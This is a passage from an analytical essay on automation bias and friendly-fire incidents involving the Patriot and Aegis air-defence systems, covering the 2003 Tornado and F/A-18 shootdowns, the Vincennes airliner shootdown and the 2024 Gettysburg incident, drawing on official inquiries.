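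According to Hawley, the Army became complacent. It had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly objects to hit by mistake. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use this mode. But engaging ballistic missiles was too complex and too fast for operators to control each step, so crews used the automatic mode against Scuds in 1991. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on the mode. After the war, the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

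### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado (ZG710) returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The main public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

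The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. It appeared to be coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and they did. The board found that they had followed those rules.

Patriot's computer had classified the track as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including the absence of an IFF reply. The programmed criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Because the classification already relied partly on the missing IFF reply, the crew's own IFF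 query was hardly an independent check.

IFF failed in both the battery and the Tornado. The battery could send queries in the encrypted Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The board considered a power failure the most likely explanation, and learned that the cockpit might not display some failures of this kind. A procedure existed for aircraft without IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew that theirs had failed. The board thought the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely, although loading them would not have saved the aircraft if the power failure disabled every mode.

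The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The board thought a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF wasn't working.

The Ministry of Defence reports that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but neither source explains where its interval starts. The difference matters because a crew with a minute could at least ask the neighbouring battery what it saw, and ten seconds allows little more than reading the display.

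The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on teaching them to identify false alarms. Waiting would have been the right decision in this case, but the crew might have been killed if they had waited and the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

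### The F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, about 50 miles south of Baghdad. CBS News identified the pilot who died as Lieutenant Nathan White.

By then, commanders had already changed how the batteries operated. Hawley reports that after the loss of the Tornado, they put the launchers on standby but left the control system in automatic mode. They wanted a second look at each target before a missile could launch. Nothing would fire until a launcher returned to ready status, so in effect somebody had to consent to a launch.

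The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error analysts later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Central Command, the U.S. headquarters for the war, said that two batteries had reported an incoming missile and that the command centre had to act quickly, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The tactical director at battalion level gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says that the director meant only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired.

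It is less clear how the jet became the target. In 2007 Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In his 2017 account, the track was false and there was no ballistic missile. The PAC-3 interceptor switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, and in this account the seeker found the F/A-18 by accident. If this is right, an IFF query on the track could not have revealed the mistake, because the track did not represent the aircraft. Central Command's published summary did not explain the misidentification.

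An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch, because it judged that there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight bias, since the board knew how the engagement had ended. He also doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

Excessive trust in the machine only partly explains the F/A-18 shootdown. Commanders had already seen the system make a fatal mistake and had added a safeguard because they no longer fully trusted it. The safeguard depended on everyone knowing what "ready" meant in the current mode. The director did accept a false missile report, and better evidence about that track might have prevented his order. But even if he had doubted the report, he could have given the same order, believing it left him time to check.

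### Forty-one thousand friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the U.S. Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. It rated the system's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. The board counted three friendly-fire incidents, including one in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy one. It also identified three shortfalls.

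Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The second problem was that air defence systems lacked a shared picture. Their communication links and their methods for matching tracks from different sensors were inadequate, so a battery could be "very much alone".

The third shortfall was the way Patriot was set up and operated. Its procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the nine missile engagements took place among some 41,000 coalition flights. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

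This is the base-rate problem from the earlier invented example, on a much larger scale. With about 60 batteries deployed, the board estimated that one of them could have observed a friendly aircraft on millions of occasions. Two fatal errors in millions of such occasions is an extremely low rate. Over the same period, however, American crews carried out only 11 engagements, and two of those, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. An operator who had watched Patriot handle thousands of tracks correctly had good reason to be impressed by it, but also to be suspicious when it identified a track as a missile.

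### Hawley's diagnosis

The 18% figure prompted Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, to ask the Army Research Laboratory for help. He complained that operators lacked vigilance and had "absolute trust in automation", and he asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted to know how the Army had got into a position where the shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than have them reconstructed again. Hawley's team spent much of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents from the official inquiries, interviewing people and watching crews train.

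Hawley first faults the designers, who in his view committed what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse of automation. The design and testing did little to establish which tasks were left to operators, or whether people could reasonably do them. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the findings did not reach operator training or procedures. The Army assumed that crews would compensate for the known errors, but never tested whether they could.

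The Army taught crews that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Crews practised fixed routines, much as they practised setting up the equipment, and the Army assessed them on how well they performed those routines. An Army board of inquiry called this training "rote drills" and judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a low standard. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key battery and battalion posts. In Hawley's view, these conditions led to automation bias, and it would be unfair to blame operators much for doing what the Army had taught them.

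Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, connect this to Patriot operators' shift from controlling engagements themselves to supervising a computer-controlled process. This shift exposed them to the loss of awareness and skill that Bainbridge and Endsley describe. Hawley later concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

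The evidence for unwarranted trust is fairly strong in the Tornado case, because British investigators independently found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. The evidence for poor vigilance, in the sense of inattention, is weaker. The crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the symbol, sent an IFF query and acted within the time they had. They had little practice in questioning a classification and few means of checking it, so poor training in judgement explains the failure better than boredom does.

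Hawley recommended redesigning the automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command so that soldiers, not the software, made the firing decisions. He also recommended developing much more expert crews. The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control, and for training on confusing scenarios that included surprises. In 2017 Hawley in effect called for calibrated trust as well, which crews would develop through experience. He wanted to keep automatic operation, which he thought necessary against a large missile attack, when operators could also cause a failure by intervening too much.

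### What the Army changed

The quickest change, made after the second shootdown, was to take the firing decision away from Patriot crews. The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that engagements with ballistic missiles are often too short for this to be practical. There were no further Patriot launches in the campaign and no more ballistic missiles to intercept, so the absence of further accidents does not show whether crews had become better at judging tracks.

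The Army then revised the software and tried out a Fire Coordination Center at battalion level. The center was meant to move firing decisions from two people in a battery's control van to a larger team with a better view of the situation, similar to the combat information centre on a Navy cruiser. The Army also added incidents like those of 2003 to training and taught operators how to query the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. But training did not get much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

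From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, Hawley's team watched the unit prepare for the first major test of these changes and saw it complete its training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", Hawley reports. Because the crews were poorly prepared, the results also couldn't show clearly whether the new software and the coordination centre worked well.

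Later evaluations were not much more encouraging. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) assessed a newer version of the software in a user test that ran from May 2012 to January 2013. *Patriot*, DOT&E's assessment for the 2013 fiscal year, found that performance had improved against some threats and worsened against others. DOT&E judged that training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements", as it had been in tests of the two previous versions. The Army had made this problem worse by transferring many of the unit's experienced operators before the test.

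However, DOT&E also reported that the Army had satisfactorily dealt with 14 of 21 earlier recommendations, though improving training was among those still open. None of these evaluations shows that the reforms made fratricide less likely. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. DOT&E was still asking the Army to test Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, the condition that had caused so much trouble in Iraq.

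### Were software and acquisition to blame?

Some critics blamed the system itself and the way the Pentagon bought it. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, asked whether chronic problems with the upgraded system had contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told MIT Technology Review that software was Patriot's main weakness and that he did not think its manufacturer, Raytheon, really understood it. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who had challenged the Army's claims about 1991, suspected that radar interference between batteries placed too close together could have created false targets, which the system then associated with real aircraft. He also thought the interceptors' homing was faulty, because they had changed course considerably to reach the jets.

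Raytheon's spokesman answered that two of the main shortfalls, identification and situational awareness, were not limited to Patriot. The Defense Science Board had written the same, but the third shortfall it listed concerned Patriot's own software, displays and operating procedures. The Army said it was correcting hardware, software and tactics. All of these parties had a stake in the answer, but the official findings support part of what each said.

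The explanations can be weighed by asking which change would have prevented each accident. At Dhahran, corrected software would have removed the error, and trust explains almost nothing. Narrower classification criteria would probably have saved the Tornado even if the Patriot crew's attitude had been the same. A more sceptical crew might also have saved it, but only by waiting or getting information from elsewhere. For the F/A-18, less interference or a better filter for false tracks would have removed the initial error. So would a control system that required a separate order to fire after the launchers returned to ready.

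Technical faults therefore explain why wrong information reached the operators, and in all three cases those faults came before the operators' trust became a factor. They don't explain why the Army gave people the job of catching such errors and then taught them not to look for any. With enemy missiles so rare, even much better software would leave some false alarms for somebody to recognise.

Hawley's own account includes the acquisition process, so the two explanations conflict less than they seem to. He describes how officials set the requirements early and evaluate the system when it is almost finished and major changes are too expensive. Testers treated operator performance as secondary and often dismissed problems as training matters for someone to fix later. The rules encouraged this. The programme manager had to produce a plan for repairing any faulty equipment that a test revealed,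 but if the test revealed poor training, the Army's evaluator had no authority to demand a plan from the commands responsible. Hawley reports that the request to release the new software after the 2006 test mostly left out the human problems that the test had found.

This makes it hard to treat trust as a separate cause that commanders could correct by telling crews to be more careful. Operators trusted Patriot too much partly because the organisation that knew about its errors had not told them. A warning that the system is fallible would also be of limited use unless it specified which tracks were doubtful and what operators could do about them.

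### What an inquiry can establish

Some causal claims from these inquiries are much firmer than others. GAO's staff examined the program instructions behind the Dhahran failure and checked the Army's correction by doing the calculations themselves, which anyone can repeat. The claim that a crew with less trust in Patriot would not have fired on the Tornado cannot be tested in this way, because nobody can rerun the engagement. It is a judgement about human behaviour, based on the crew's training, their statements and the options they had.

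The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors. Only one, firing doctrine and crew training, directly concerns how far the crew trusted the system. The others include the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the missing communications and the aircraft's IFF. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The list does not rank the factors, and correcting any one of several might have prevented the accident. One can therefore accurately describe the accident as a failure of trust, IFF or planning, depending on which factor one wants to fix.

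Public accounts also leave out much of the evidence. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, and the British document is a non-technical summary for Parliament. The board warned that there was often too little data to determine exact causes. The American investigation of the F/A-18 loss took more than 20 months to appear. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the investigation attributed the loss to operators at two batteries. Hawley, who had access to documents from the inquiries, placed most of the responsibility higher in the organisation. He had predicted this kind of accident in 1992, which supports his theory but also gave him a reason to see it confirmed.

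Inquiries are also limited because they begin with accidents. The Army's training also produced the crews who engaged nine ballistic missiles, and quickly accepting the system's output may have helped them. Estimating how much trust contributed to the shootdowns would require comparing them with cases in which Patriot misclassified a friendly aircraft but the crew held fire, and with real attacks in which a crew hesitated. The near misses of 1991 might have provided some cases of the first kind, but the public record of them is anecdotal.

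## The shootdowns by the cruisers Vincennes and Gettysburg

The U.S. Navy's Aegis combat system does much the same job at sea as Patriot on land, and Aegis crews have also shot down aircraft that were no threat to them. In July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with about 290 people on board. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed a second. The *Vincennes* crew misread accurate data from the system, while the crew on duty on the *Gettysburg* didn't know that some of the system's inputs were failing.

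### Aegis and its stored rules

Aegis connects a ship's main radar, the computers that keep its tracks, and its missile launchers. The crew works in a combat information centre, where a small readout on each operator's console gives the speed, course, altitude and IFF replies of the track the operator has selected. Senior officers also watch large screens that show the tracks as symbols on a map. Admiral William Crowe, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1988, pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which people had to judge for themselves.

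A crew configures the system's automatic responses by switching on stored rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. Kahn and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compare these rules with the Patriot modes they most resemble.

| Stored rule in Aegis | What the system does when the rule is on | Closest Patriot setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
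| IFF | Sends IFF queries within a chosen area | Automatic identification |
| Identification | Labels a track friend, unknown or hostile from its location, speed, course and IFF reply | Automatic identification |
| Drop-Track | Removes tracks that look false, such as weather clutter | Automatic identification |
| Auto SM | Picks out threatening targets and notifies the crew, who must fire | Semi-automatic engagement |
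| Auto-Special | Fires at targets that meet set parameters unless someone stops it | Automatic engagement |

The crew can turn on the first three rules separately or together. An "unknown" label on the screen may therefore come from an operator's judgement or from a rule that someone turned on earlier, and an officer who doubts the label needs to know which.

An operator pressed a button to authorise firing the missiles at the Iranian airliner, and the captain turned a key. No stored rule fired them. The ship's close-range gun was in automatic mode at the time, but its hold-fire setting was on.

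### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense released as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, so it could compare what the system recorded with what the crew remembered. The tapes did not show what the captain and his two senior officers did at their own displays.

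On the morning of 3 July, the *Vincennes* and a frigate were in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. Iran Air 655, a routine flight to Dubai, took off 27 minutes late at 06:47 GMT from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack around the 4 July weekend. The *Vincennes* crew also knew that an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American warship, the USS *Stark*, the year before.

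| Time (GMT) | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Events on the *Vincennes* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | 47 | not given | Radar detects the aircraft; an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
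| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 | Captain Will Rogers decides to wait |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of a descent start to reach Rogers late in this minute |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 | The missile hits |

Seven minutes and 8 seconds passed between detection and impact. Rogers learned of a possible threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, but he spent much of that time on the gunboats, which he considered more dangerous. One of the ship's guns had jammed with a round in it. To keep the other gun pointed at the boats, the ship turned at full rudder and 30 knots, which threw books and equipment off the desks in the combat information centre. General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, estimated that Rogers actually had less than a minute to decide.

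The ship sent repeated radio warnings on the military and international distress frequencies and got no reply. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to be listening. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

Time pressure explains much of what happened. The investigation concluded that about 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. That was too little time to investigate an unknown aircraft from scratch, but probably enough for an officer to check its altitude, since reading it off a console takes a few seconds.

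### How an airliner became an F-14

The airliner's transponder replied throughout with the Mode III code 6760. Both civil and military aircraft use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Intelligence had linked the Mode II code 1100 to Iranian F-14s. At about 06:50, the ship's identification supervisor announced that he had received code 1100.

The main system on the *Vincennes* matched each IFF reply to a track, and it never matched a Mode II reply to the airliner. The supervisor was using a separate panel that displayed replies from a chosen distance and direction, whether or not they came from the track he had selected. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but the area the panel accepted replies from stayed near the airfield because an operator had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions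 that day carried signals unusually far along the sea surface, and Fogarty concluded that the Mode II code could have come from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas.

To avoid this mistake, the supervisor needed to remember that the listening area did not move with the aircraft, but he did not need to know how the panel's electronics worked. Crews can learn a limit like this quickly and forget it under pressure. Fogarty recommended finding a way to make the listening area follow the selected track automatically.

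Another operator, the tactical information coordinator, queried the aircraft again and received only Mode III. By then a colleague had attached the label "F-14" to the track on the large screen. An officer who saw the aircraft slowly climbing stood up and told Rogers that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgment, but nobody pursued the possibility.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false code mattered. Crowe didn't think it was critical, because without it the aircraft would still have been unidentified and assumed hostile, and Iranian fighters had flown with no IFF reply during fighting in April. Crist wrote that after the false code, the air-defence team were convinced they faced an F-14. Crowe may be right that Rogers' duty to defend the ship would have been the same, but a crew that is sure of an aircraft's identity interprets later evidence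 differently.

### A climb reported as a descent

The ranges and altitudes Rogers heard were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began to report that it was descending. He used every gap on the voice circuit to give updates because he feared the gun battle was distracting the officers, and by the end he was reportedly shouting. The tapes show that the airliner climbed continuously until the missile hit it. The ship's radar and the altitude reports from the airliner's transponder both show this climb.

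Rogers' principal air-defence adviser passed on the report that the aircraft was descending without checking it, although his console would have shown the altitude rising. He told the inquiry that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers did not usually read a console himself and trusted this officer, who had served on the ship for five years. Rogers had moved him to a new position for the Gulf deployment, leaving a less experienced officer in the post that would normally have provided a second check.

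Several of the crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet at or near launch, when the tapes show nearly 13,000. The airliner fell through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after missile impact, and Fogarty concluded that one supervisor had remembered this reading as an earlier one. Such errors make it hard to establish what the crew believed before they fired, because they gave many of their accounts after seeing the aircraft fall.

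The errors about the aircraft also persisted after the engagement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe said in his first public statement that the aircraft had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet outside its air corridor. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor, a few miles from the centre line.

A second American ship, the frigate USS *Sides*, was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft, which allows a comparison that the Patriot inquiries lacked. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it would not pass close to him and was sending out no military radar signals, and partly because he thought an F-14 had little ability to attack ships. Two of his crew identified it as a regular passenger flight. However, the *Sides* was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not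 flying towards it, so its captain could more easily stay calm.

Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had used Aegis as his only source of tactical information. Neglecting the system's readings is closer to disuse than to misuse, but the people in the chain did so because they trusted each other, and none of them seems to have distrusted the computer.

### Stress, displays and track numbers

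Fogarty could not explain the reports of a descent from the data, so he asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They arrived after the hearings had closed and suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of a situation unconsciously rejects or distorts evidence that doesn't fit. Fogarty wrote that stress, fixation on a task and this kind of distortion may have played a major role. He also raised a simpler possibility, that the coordinator had confused range with altitude on his readout or had called out only ranges, which others took for altitudes. An approaching aircraft's range keeps falling, so either mistake would sound like a descent.

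*Machine Failing*, an article on how software procurement contributes to military accidents, puts more weight on the displays. Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at the contractor RCA in the 1970s, had used similar systems on ships during the Vietnam War. He wanted Aegis to show how fast a target's altitude was changing, and recalls screaming at his boss about it. Without this indicator, an operator had to remember or write down an earlier altitude and compare it with the current one. The large screens did not show altitude.

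Jaffe blames the way the Navy bought the software. RCA, which Fogarty's report never mentions, wrote a specification, and the Navy reviewed it and then held a single meeting of a few hours. Testing did little to make up for this. A government audit published three weeks after the shootdown reported that crews in Aegis trials could predict roughly where the test threats would come from, and when.

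The most specific criticism concerns the aircraft's track number. The *Vincennes* first reported the airliner over the data link between ships as track 4474, and the number then changed to 4131. *Machine Failing* relates a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway in which Aegis may have switched automatically to a number the *Sides* had entered. The number 4474 then passed to a U.S. Navy aircraft coming in to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the *Vincennes* who asked for the altitude of 4474 would have got that of the Navy aircraft, which really was descending.

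The U.S. Department of Defense timeline gives this theory some support. During 06:52, an operator on the *Vincennes* selected track 4474 for five seconds, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The identification supervisor later recalled the airliner flying at 445 knots, but the tapes show about 380. Some of the crew also recalled that the airliner first seemed to descend at about this time, when it was 20 to 25 miles away. Fogarty found no mix-up of tracks on the grounds that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that doesn't rule out confusion over the reuse of 4474.

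The theory explains the reports that reached Rogers less well. The number 4474 dropped out of the system about 40 seconds after the operator selected it, and the coordinator began reporting a descent after 06:53:45. If these times are right, the old number was already gone by then. A misdirected query might have started the belief that the aircraft was descending, but somebody must have kept repeating it without a reading to support it. Mistaking range for altitude would better explain these last reports.

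The official and later explanations overlap more than they appear to. Fogarty called Aegis's performance excellent but also recommended considering an option to show altitude on the large screens. Crowe wanted the Navy to consider displaying whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and asked for more work on helping commanders pick out crucial information. Aegis could have "functioned as designed" and still been poorly designed. A weakness of the stress explanation is that it can account for almost any gap between the tapes and the testimony. The medical team also had no direct way to test it. The Navy later ran a research programme on tactical decisions under stress, which included tests of new displays.

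An indicator on the large screen would probably have helped most, because Rogers and his adviser could have seen it without asking anyone. If it had appeared only on the adviser's own readout, it might have gone unread, as the altitude did. It is less certain that the indicator would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that any single piece of information would have been decisive. Rogers gave more than a dozen reasons for considering the aircraft hostile, and several of them, such as its course towards his ship, were true.

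### The Gettysburg in the Red Sea

In 2024 the *Gettysburg* was the air-defence commander for the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman*'s strike group. Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships in the area more than 200 times since October 2023. On 21 December the strike group launched its first attack on Houthi targets, and the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

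The Navy released its 152-page command investigation in December 2025 after redacting names and many of the conclusions. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) are the main public accounts of its contents, and both quote it at length.

The confusion began with the planning of the strikes, in which the *Gettysburg* took no part. The air wing circulated an air-defence brief that did not reach every unit and lacked the air-defence commander's full approval. Link 16, the data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening. Commanders also moved aircraft from strike missions to air defence. This surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to raise his concern.

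Shortly before midnight GMT, several jets were returning to the carrier. Observers on the *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Two approaching Super Hornets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew took them for cruise missiles. The cruiser fired two missiles within about a minute.

The crew of the first jet watched the missile rise and assumed it was aimed at a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected and survived. The second jet's pilot saw the explosion, switched on his afterburners and told his colleague to wait a moment before ejecting. The motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The *Gettysburg* had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

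A lawyer on the strike group's staff was among the first to notice the mistake, after seeing friendly symbols on what the staff had taken for a cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The investigators found that the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, and that people on the *Gettysburg* ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

### What the crew knew about the faults

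Watchstanders told investigators that the cruiser's IFF had failed often and in several ways during the deployment. The display sometimes showed old replies as if they were current, did not show Mode 5 (the encrypted military mode), or failed to match IFF replies with tracks from the network that pools radar data between ships. Link 16 had also become noticeably worse in the preceding weeks.

Other sensors were of limited help. The *Gettysburg* had reduced its radar coverage to let its helicopter land and restored it only shortly before the engagements, so the crew probably had little history of where the jets had come from. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

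Many people on board knew the IFF was unreliable, but TWZ reports that those on duty did not know it was failing at that moment. Reports of the faults had not gone up the chain of command properly. The investigation refers to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

This lack of knowledge can lead an operator to judge a track hostile when it is probably friendly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the unidentified tracks near a ship are hostile and never answer IFF, and the rest are friendly. If a healthy IFF system gets a reply from 98% of friendly aircraft, a track that doesn't answer is about 72% likely to be hostile. If a fault on the ship loses half of those replies, the likelihood falls to about 9%. The screen looks the same in both cases, so an officer who doesn't know about the fault will still act as if the figure were 72%.

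Lack of practice together made the problem worse. The *Gettysburg* had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group and had returned to the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. One strike group official complained that a joint exercise at sea had lasted only two days, so the group had no chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. A crew that has often watched a carrier recover its aircraft is more likely to recognise that pattern without IFF.

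The investigators concluded that the decision to fire was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to the captain. The redactions make it difficult to tell how much of that information Hodges had and how much was elsewhere in the strike group. The jets were approaching a carrier that was landing aircraft, and the staff lawyer could see friendly symbols in the minute the shooting began, so the correct identification was available somewhere. The investigators also wrote that the captain had low awareness of the situation and that his team couldn't help him regain it.

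U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to a lack of integrated training, cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning colleagues speaking up firmly when a commander may be wrong. Its summary doesn't mention the equipment. But one Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, and another said the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The summary is accurate but incomplete, and someone who read only that would conclude that the problem lay entirely with the people.

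### Sound data and degraded data

Advice to trust the system more would have had opposite effects on the two ships. An officer on the *Vincennes* who believed the altitude readout over his colleagues would have known that the aircraft was climbing. But if an officer on the *Gettysburg* had believed the display, he would have seen two unknown tracks and no sign that they were friendly. The *Gettysburg* crew needed information about the state of the system's inputs, which general advice about trust would not have provided.

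The contrast between the two shootdowns is not absolute. One of the *Vincennes*' displays gave a misleading reading when the IFF panel picked up a code from the wrong place. Faulty equipment alone does not explain the *Gettysburg* shootdown, since people failed to pass on what they knew about the faults. On both ships, an early label ("F-14" on the *Vincennes*, "unknown" on the *Gettysburg*) stayed on the track while people who might have corrected it were busy or not heard.

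The two inquiries also judged the captains by different standards. Fogarty considered the information Rogers had used, found that he had acted prudently, and recommended no disciplinary action against anyone. Crist issued the air-defence adviser a mild letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense withdrew. The 2025 investigators considered all the information available to Hodges and called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent", partly because they found that he could have understood and mitigated the equipment faults and his team's lack of proficiency. The Navy had relieved him of command in January 2025.

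The later standard comes close to requiring commanders to understand the condition of the support system. That seems reasonable when a captain has weeks to learn about a recurring fault. But Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded U.S. naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the accumulated risk from the strike group's equipment and proficiency. A captain also can't easily make up for a lack of joint training, since that training depends on where his superiors send the ship.

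### Navy and Army approaches to automation

Kahn and colleagues use Aegis and Patriot to argue that organisations can run similar technology in very different ways. They describe the Army as biased towards the system, because it favoured automatic operation in its guidance and encouraged soldiers during training to accept the results. They describe the Navy as biased towards the human, because several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track and can do it manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. The Navy also warned sailors during training that the equipment might fail.

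They think the *Vincennes* shows that people the Navy had taught to be sceptical can still fail to trust a system that is right. This fits the facts about altitude, but they also write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, which goes beyond Fogarty's findings. The system recorded a climbing aircraft with a Mode III code. This was consistent with an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III, and an operator had labelled the track as an assumed enemy from the start.

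The 2024 shootdown fits the contrast in one respect, because the Navy had kept people in charge of the decision to fire, as Kahn and colleagues describe. The investigators treated that decision as the captain's, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that Aegis fired on its own.

It fits less well on trust. A bias towards human judgement should have made the *Gettysburg*'s crew suspicious of IFF, especially since it had been failing for weeks. Instead they assumed that it worked, much as the Patriot crews in 2003 assumed that their system's classifications were right. An organisation can reserve every firing decision for people and still leave them dependent on automated data that they don't question. Involving more people also adds little protection if they all look at the same track and nobody challenges the captain.

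A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warns crews that their IFF equipment may well be working improperly. If a contact does not reply, they should get as many other units as possible to look at it, but if time is short, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". This rule is sensible for a ship alone in the open ocean, but near a carrier that is landing its own aircraft, it makes a fault in the ship's equipment a reason to fire. It is not public whether the *Gettysburg*'s crew learned this rule, and Navy guidance may have changed since 1991.

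The record also doesn't show which service's approach is safer. More than 30 Navy ships took part in the recent fighting around the Red Sea, but there is no public count of how many friendly aircraft they tracked or how often a crew correctly held fire, so nobody can compare their error rate with Patriot's in 2003. The services also work under different conditions. A cruiser has a larger team than a Patriot battery and can often detect aircraft further away, but it may have to defend itself and a carrier while the carrier's own aircraft fly back towards them.

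## What operators say they need to know

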